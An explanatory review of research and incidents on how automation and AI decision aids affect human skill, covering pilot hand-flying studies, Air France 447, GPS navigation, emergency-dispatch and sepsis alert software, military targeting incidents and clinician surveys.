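Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline who had all just passed a licence check. In a simulator, each pilot had to approach a runway in cloud with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. The runway never came into view, so they also had to abandon the landing and climb away. An examiner judged that 78% flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22% were tolerable but noticeably weaker.

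Total flying hours made no clear difference to how well the pilots flew, but recent practice did. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month (from none to ten) held their speed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation between pilots. Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 74 measures of flying, and around four should have looked significant by chance. Twelve did, so the pattern is probably real even if some of the individual results are not. Ebbatson and colleagues published the main findings as a journal article in 2010.

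Pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more. Haslbeck and Hoermann largely avoided this problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016) by comparing short-haul and long-haul pilots, because a pilot's routes mostly determine how often they land. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand without a flight director. The short-haul pilots landed 16 or 17 times a month, and the long-haul pilots two or three times. The long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

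The result is good evidence that pilots lose precision without practice. It is weaker evidence that automation is the reason they lack practice, because long-haul pilots would land less often than short-haul pilots even in aircraft with no autopilot. The paper's subtitle nevertheless attributes the loss of skill to automation.

### Working out what is wrong

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested pilots' control of the aircraft separately from the thinking that goes with it. The 16 Boeing 747 pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. When they followed the arrival route in a simulator without autopilot or flight director, they missed only one of 48 course assignments and five of 48 altitude assignments.

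Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while the other two studies measured precision. The findings can differ without contradicting each other, because a pilot can become less precise and still fly safely.

The same pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and charts instead of the flight computer. Only one of the 16 finished without an error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment. The serious errors came when they stopped checking where they were and what had to happen next, checks the computer normally does for them.

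The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
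| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed the cue, but many then failed to look for more information or worked out the problem only after following the faulty instrument. The pilots would have scored nearly full marks on a test that measured only whether they noticed something odd.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. Their minds were on something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they steered without any help. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). This suggests that pilots may keep the skill if they follow what the automation is doing. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlations could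 also arise because less attentive people do worse at everything.

The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show that their skills had declined. They may never have been good at diagnosing faults like these. Casner and colleagues rely partly on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated significantly. That is stronger evidence that thinking skills fade faster than control skills, but those pilots had stopped flying, whereas airline pilots still watch the automation fly the plane.

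### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the events over the Atlantic a few hours later. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain was on a rest break, so two copilots were in charge.

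The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The stall warning started 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

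The original fault, a wrong speed reading, lasted no more than about a minute on any display. According to BEA's simulation of the first 54 seconds, the aircraft's altitude would have changed very little if the pilot had left the controls alone.

The copilots noticed that they had lost the speed readings and said so aloud, but they did not connect this cue with unreliable airspeed, a situation for which there is a standard procedure. The investigators think the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast rather than too slow. He said he had the impression of going fast and pulled the engines back to idle. The aircraft was shaking, as it does near a stall, but his theoretical training had also linked shaking with excessive speed.

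The flight director may have made things worse. Its crossbars disappeared and came back several times, and when the long stall warning began, they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly. The investigators consider it likely that this influenced him, which would make his response a commission error. The stall warning was also designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it fell silent at times while the aircraft was still stalled, which probably added to the captain's confusion.

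The report doesn't establish that the pilots had forgotten how to fly, although people often cite the accident as an example of this. The copilots had never trained for hand-flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill. A startling alarm, confusing displays and poor communication between them also contributed, and there is no way to test whether a crew with recent hand-flying practice would have done better.

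The investigators examined 13 other flights on which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed readings. The autopilot disconnected every time. As far as the data show, no crew followed the procedure, and four did not identify the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, because the pilots concentrated on keeping the aircraft steady or descended to gain a safety margin. Failing to diagnose the fault was therefore common, but survivable for at least a short time if the pilot did nothing drastic.

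Thirteen safe flights are still too few to show how rare a loss of control would be. Even if one crew in ten lost control in this situation, there would be about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of 13 safe flights in a row. Neither the accident nor these flights can show how many crashes automation has prevented, which anyone deciding how much automation to use would need to know.

### Accountants who did not know what to ask for

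Missing skills can also become apparent gradually after a system is removed. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company that had used specialised software for more than a decade to account for the falling value of its clients' equipment and other fixed assets. The task is complicated in Finland because the figures for a company's accounts can differ from those for its taxes. In 2015 the company replaced the software with a general accounting system that left much of the work to its staff.

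The accountants had a chance to say what the new system should do, but they could not name everything the old one had done. The company left out what someone had called a "luxury feature". Later the balance sheets stopped matching, and the accountants discovered that nobody had allocated certain depreciation differences for two years. The old software had always allocated them, and the accountants had not known that this was necessary.

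The staff recovered by working backwards from the old program's results, writing their own manuals, taking courses and paying the old supplier for advice on the hardest cases. Their manager disliked the change but thought they now understood the work better and would be more likely to question a wrong figure.

The evidence is narrower than Lenharo (2026) makes it sound in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, which reports that the accountants "had forgotten how to do several routine work tasks". The researchers carried out 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had used both systems. One of the two accountants among them had lost a skill. The other had never done the work without the software, so hers was a case of never-skilling. The researchers did not test anyone's accuracy before or after the change. The case is valuable mainly because it shows that people can lose track of what a reliable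 system does, which makes it hard to plan for its removal.

### Finding the way without satellite navigation

The evidence of skill loss is weaker for satellite navigation (GPS) than for aircraft automation. University of Padua's *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* summarises a review by Miola and colleagues of 23 studies, 18 of which they combined statistically. People who used GPS more tended to have poorer mental maps of their surroundings and a poorer sense of direction. PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* adds that these associations were very weak and may arise because people who get lost easily use GPS more.

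Research that follows people over time could help show whether GPS use weakens spatial memory or people with weaker memory rely more on GPS. The blog post *Does relying on GPS weaken your ability to navigate?* describes a follow-up study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which heavier GPS use went with weaker spatial memory. The researchers doubted that a failing memory had driven people to GPS, because heavier users did not report a worsening sense of direction. But people may not notice such a decline, so their reports are only modest evidence that GPS use weakened their memory.

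Other results are mixed. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study that found no link between reliance on GPS and how well people found their way. *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,065 adults, with results consistent with GPS hindering younger people from developing navigation skills. However, the survey relied on people's own ratings of their sense of direction, and younger adults differ from older ones in many ways besides GPS use.

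The clearest harm from navigation devices is to people's learning of a particular route. In a simulated driving experiment by Fenech and colleagues (2010), people given spoken turn-by-turn directions were worse at recognising scenes along the way and slower at repeating the journey. This resembles the experiments in which students given answers learned less. The driving experiment shows that people learn less about a place while a device guides them, but not that they lose a general ability to find their way.

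### What practice can keep up

Aviation usually addresses skill loss by requiring practice. Casner and colleagues explain that the rules reflect early research on forgetting. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight, as long as there are no passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which takes more thought. These rules address pilots who have stopped flying, but not those who fly often and let automation control the plane. Many airlines allow those pilots to fly by hand occasionally on ordinary flights.

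Hand-flying may not exercise the skill that matters most. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director on, and only two sometimes turned both off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. The flight director displays crossbars for the pilot to steer towards, so the pilot practises controlling the plane while the system still determines where to go. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough to keep pilots' instrument reading sharp. Pilots also told Ebbatson that they felt caught, because turning the automation off increases their workload and the risk of straying off course, but leaving it on lets their skills fade.

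After the crash of Air France 447, the BEA recommended that the European regulator, EASA, require regular exercises in hand-flying near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked for training scenarios that surprise the crew. The existing exercises were repetitive and familiar, so a pilot could pass by remembering what came next.

Some evidence supports this criticism. In Casner's study, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during airline training handled the three faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which may not prepare pilots for others. The groups are too small to rule out a useful benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that any kind of practice will help.

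The evidence for regular hand-flying is mostly correlations between recent practice and precise control. None of these studies assigned some pilots to extra practice and others to none, then tested them all with an unexpected, unfamiliar failure months later. Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible, since airlines already put their pilots through simulator checks. Hospitals could also use it as a model. Switching off the software one day a week may keep doctors used to working alone, but it won't give them practice at noticing when the software is wrong.

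### When a lost skill no longer matters

Practice takes time and money, and some skills may not be worth maintaining. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade told a health conference in New York that he once worried younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now treat many of those complications without open surgery.

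Even researchers who warn about skill loss accept some of it. Penttinen writes in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go if they want the benefits of automation. Skill loss becomes a problem when workers remain responsible for a task they no longer understand and can't respond if the automation fails. Rinta-Kahila, quoted in iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, thinks people should accept their dependence on technology and decide which skills to keep, citing pilots as people who should keep theirs.

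Whether a skill can go depends on how often the system fails, how much warning people get, and whether the fallback needs the lost skill. These can be combined in a rough formula:

harm per year = failures per year × share of failures in which nobody with the skill can help in time × extra harm in each such case

Suppose one system fails 20 times a year, but a skilled colleague can step in 95% of the time. Another fails once a year, with no time to get help. With either system, people who have lost the skill face one failure a year without skilled help. How much skill loss matters therefore depends on whether help is available in time, as well as on how often the system fails.

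| Lost skill | When people need it | Warning | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way by map | The device or signal fails | Little, but the driver can usually stop | Road signs or asking someone |
| Accounting for assets by hand | The company drops the software | Months | The lost skill, with time to relearn it or buy help |
| Open surgery | Keyhole instruments can't deal with a complication | Perhaps minutes | Another surgeon who can operate, if one is close enough |
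| Hand-flying at high altitude | The autopilot disconnects | None | Steady control at once, then a diagnosis |

Most drivers can safely lose some of their skill at reading maps, but a search party in the mountains needs that skill because its members may have nobody to ask. It is harder to judge whether surgeons can safely lose skill at open surgery, because Chehade referred only to "many" complications and gave no figures for the rest. A hospital could keep a few surgeons who can still open an abdomen, which is cheaper than training everyone, but it would have to make sure they could reach the operating theatre in time.

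This arrangement failed on Air France 447. The captain, the experienced colleague on call, was only a short distance from the cockpit. By the time he returned, the aircraft had stalled, the two copilots could not explain what had happened, and he had missed the events that would have helped him understand it.

Chehade's example also concerns technique rather than recognition. A surgeon who can't open an abdomen can still see that the patient is bleeding and call someone who can operate. A doctor who has relied on an AI advisor to recognise problems may not realise that help is needed. For two years, the accountants didn't ask for help with the missing allocations because they didn't know anything was missing.

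## Deployed systems, incidents and practitioners' reports

Emergency services already use software meant to catch what their staff miss. Records of its use involve real patients and deadlines, which laboratory experiments lack. But most of these records have no comparison group, and hardly any include a measure of how well the staff would do with the software switched off. A trial on Copenhagen's emergency telephone line comes closest to providing both.

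### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

People who call an ambulance may not realise that the patient's heart has stopped, so the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says, then explain how to give chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyses emergency calls and estimates the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. If the chance is high enough, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were about a confirmed arrest.

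| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software detected more arrests but also raised many more false alarms. The researchers randomly showed dispatchers about half of the alerts and hid the rest to test whether the alerts helped. Among arrests the software correctly detected, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared.

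The alerts changed very little, and the dispatchers seem to have kept relying on their own assessment. In 22 cases, they saw a correct alert and still missed the arrest. Sánchez describes a similar result in a trial with written cases, where doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These results do not establish that the alerts were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better. Dispatchers already recognised about nine in ten of these arrests without an alert, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. The trial could easily have failed to detect a benefit even if the alerts had prevented half of the misses.

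The dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because more than 80% of the alerts were false. Following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups, but sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency calls, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That may be worthwhile when a patient will die without help, but it's a decision for the ambulance service, and a dispatcher can't easily make it during a call.

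The trial provides less evidence on whether false alerts misled dispatchers, because the researchers excluded calls without a confirmed arrest from the main comparison. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac-arrest response to about two thirds of the calls with false alerts, but the researchers reported only a combined figure for shown and hidden alerts. A higher share among the shown alerts would have suggested commission errors.

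Omission errors were unlikely because dispatchers couldn't take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart was beating. The researchers hid half of the alerts, and the software was down for a quarter of all calls. In ordinary use, dispatchers would see every alert, so the absence of one would be more reassuring. But the software missed 15% of arrests, and a dispatcher who had stopped listening closely would do the most harm on those calls.

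The same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts. Blomberg and colleagues point out that they might have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would hide some of the software's benefit. If they had instead become dependent on the alerts, their results could have worsened in both groups, and the comparison would not have shown it. Because the calls with hidden alerts show unaided performance over 16 months, comparing the first few months with the last few would be an easy way to look for learning or deskilling. A fair test would also need dispatchers who had never seen an alert.

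### Strokes treated sooner

Alerts can also save time after someone has recognised the emergency. In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and a specialist can remove it through a tube. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested software that looks for these blockages on brain scans and alerts the stroke team on their phones. Four Houston hospitals switched it on one after another, on dates fixed in advance, and the researchers chose most of the order at random. The staggered start helps separate the software's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway.

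The study included 243 patients who had a clot removed. After adjusting for age, sex and stroke severity, the researchers found that treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The typical wait had been 100 minutes. The odds of living independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high, but the confidence interval (0.42 to 4.0) is too wide to show whether patients benefited.

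Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than you would expect from an 11-minute gain, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, one of the more dangerous sites for one, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

It's also unclear how much the alert contributed. The same phone app let the whole team look at the scans and message one another, and the researchers think people may have worked faster because colleagues could see the alert. A hospital that introduced only the messaging might have saved several of the 11 minutes. And because the study included only patients who had the procedure, it can't show whether doctors became better or worse at spotting strokes that the software missed.

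A more recent study adds little on this point. In *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 84 patients treated before one hospital introduced software from the same company, Viz.ai, with 138 treated afterwards. They report faster treatment, but the patients were treated between 2018 and 2022, the study had no comparison hospital, and one of the researchers works for Viz.ai.

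### Sepsis alerts, old and new

The best-known disappointment among deployed systems is the sepsis prediction model made by Epic Systems, a medical-records software company. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research on hospital inpatients found that the first version caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would miss 67 and flag about 240 patients who didn't have it.

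Sánchez notes that hospital staff had not detected the model's poor overall performance in routine use. A doctor can see that an alert is wrong for a particular patient, but no single doctor sees enough patients to estimate how many cases of sepsis the model misses. Skill at recognising sepsis is therefore a limited safeguard against a bad model, and someone also has to count the model's errors.

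Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The 12% for the old version isn't comparable with the new version's results, because the old version was catching far fewer cases at that setting. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alarms are still false. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

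False alarms matter more when staff need to act soon. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Nurses and doctors who learn to dismiss these alerts will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

The model is also least useful at the start of an emergency. Its developer advises against relying on its scores in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time, between 10% and 30% of all cases. Emergency doctors have to recognise sepsis in these patients without the model.

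When the model correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. That lead is encouraging, but a doctor may suspect sepsis before ordering anything. The researchers counted only patients who eventually received tests and antibiotics for an infection, so the results omit anyone whose sepsis went entirely unrecognised. Data on those patients would be needed to tell whether doctors had become worse at noticing sepsis.

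### The USS Vincennes

Military investigations show in more detail how a crew came to misread a situation. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz only about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. While fighting Iranian gunboats, the crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One of them had also reported a military signal, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Fogarty concluded that after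 the report of a military signal, the crew unconsciously made new information fit the attack they were expecting.

The recognition-primed model describes this better than automation bias, which fits poorly because the computer had the correct data and the crew did not follow it. The crew had settled on a type of situation, and the climbing altitude should have contradicted their expectations, but they misread it. The displays made this misreading easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

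The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat. That suggests the available information was good enough to assess the aircraft correctly. But his ship was not in a gunfight, so the comparison can't show whether the Vincennes crew were less skilled or just under more pressure.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system misled its operators into a commission error, meaning that they acted on wrong automated advice. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

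A British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed and that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its operators had less chance to check with anyone else. If they had waited, the aircraft would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

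The inquiry also found that the operators had been trained to react quickly, trust the system and recognise threats in general, but not to identify false alarms. This was a gap in training rather than deskilling, since nobody had taught them the skill they needed. They also couldn't see the aircraft, so almost everything they knew about it came from the same system they would have had to question.

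In early April, Patriot missiles also shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the system's performance. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, and asked for more operator involvement. Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in this war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If every mission had passed within range and the software had misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

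The crew of the Vincennes had good data and misread it, so a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing could have helped them. The Patriot operators needed a second source of information and practice with false alarms. Neither investigation had data on how well the crews assessed aircraft without their systems, so neither can show that using those systems had weakened the crews' judgement.

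### The school in Minab

Much less is reliably known about a recent case. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

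These explanations have different implications. Outdated intelligence can mislead an experienced analyst as easily as a computer. If officers ignored a warning, someone may have recognised the danger and failed to persuade them. Over-reliance would be automation bias, but it could affect people whose skills were intact. At more than 1,000 targets a day, or about one every minute and a half, anyone checking them may have had too little time to do it properly.

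Nothing published so far shows that analysts caught such errors before they had the system, so the case is not evidence of deskilling.

### What ambulance crews say

*From 911 to Hospital* reports interviews with 25 American ambulance workers in June and July 2025. Nine stressed the risk of over-reliance on AI and loss of skill, especially among less experienced colleagues. Eleven worried about losing professional autonomy, and one paramedic feared that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around".

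Most of this was prediction, since few crew members used AI while treating patients. They used it mainly for learning, for example to invent practice cases or to review a diagnosis after the patient had reached hospital. That resembles how Go players use their programs between games, and it may help. Crews said discussions after a call were often brief or didn't happen, so software that helped them review a case could provide feedback they lack.

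Nineteen of the 25 also described information becoming distorted between the caller and the crew. One had been sent several times to patients reported to have abdominal pain who were in fact in full cardiac arrest. Crews have learned to check what they find against what dispatch told them. If they kept this habit, it might also protect them from bad advice from an AI system.

The interviews are weaker evidence about expert recognition than a sample of 25 suggests, because 12 of the participants were basic-level technicians with an average of 2.4 years' experience. One technician said that going by instinct leads to mistakes and that crews should follow protocol. For technicians early in their careers, the more pressing question is whether an AI advisor will stop them from developing that instinct.

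### What doctors and nurses fear

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) reported that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills to AI, and news reports often cite these figures. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States in March 2026. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software, so it has an interest in how clinicians see rival AI tools. With samples of this size, the difference between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance.

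The survey asked how concerned people were about "deskilling", which could mean their own skills or the profession's. A larger survey separated the two. For the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,163 physicians rated their concern on a five-point scale. The shares who chose one of the top two ratings were:

| Whose skills | Physicians concerned |
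|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Their own | 28% |

The high figure for trainees fits the theory that people who have not yet learned the cues have the most to lose. The gap between respondents' worry about colleagues and their worry about themselves is harder to justify, because most respondents are somebody else's colleague. Doctors may be underestimating their own risk, though it is also reasonable to worry about a large group when only some of its members are likely to lose skill. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more likely to worry about themselves (35%) than those with more than thirty (21%).

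Neither survey tested how well respondents performed without AI. Only 17% of the physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI to assist with diagnosis, while far more used it to summarise research or write notes. Most therefore had little experience of the kind of advice that might weaken their diagnostic skill, and their fears are predictions that may prove correct.

Practitioners who worry about losing a skill might practise more, which could reduce the loss. People may also lose a skill without knowing it, much as the students who learned with a chatbot overestimated how much they had learned. A hospital therefore cannot tell from how worried its staff are whether its doctors have kept their skills.

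### What hospitals are doing

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. At Banner Health, an American hospital group, managers examine every AI tool before it reaches trainees (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Focusing on trainees makes sense, since they seem most at risk and a hospital can decide when in their training to introduce a tool. But examining a tool in advance can't show what trainees will have learned after using it for a year.

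Other controls that hospitals describe as AI governance address different problems. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, that has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. In the example it gives, CommonSpirit dropped a supplier of note-taking software over its use of patient data. Approving a safe product is a separate task from protecting the skills of the people who use it, though such a committee could also require a plan for keeping staff in practice.

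Staff may not know about the rules. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 27% of clinicians were aware of a published policy on generative AI at their workplace. Of those, 22% said the policy set out which responsibilities belonged to clinicians and which to the AI tools.

Training is the other common proposal. In *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care* (Becker's Hospital Review), Marc Benoy, who leads nursing informatics at Summa Health in Ohio, warns that nurses who don't understand how a system reaches its conclusions can more easily trust it too much. Teaching them this may help, but the doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI still made many errors when its advice was wrong.

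Tanner quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, on software failures: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Hospitals could test whether staff are also less accurate without it. In Copenhagen, outages were spread randomly across the day and among dispatchers. A hospital with similar outages could compare its staff's decisions with and without the software, then repeat the comparison each year to see whether unaided decisions were getting worse.
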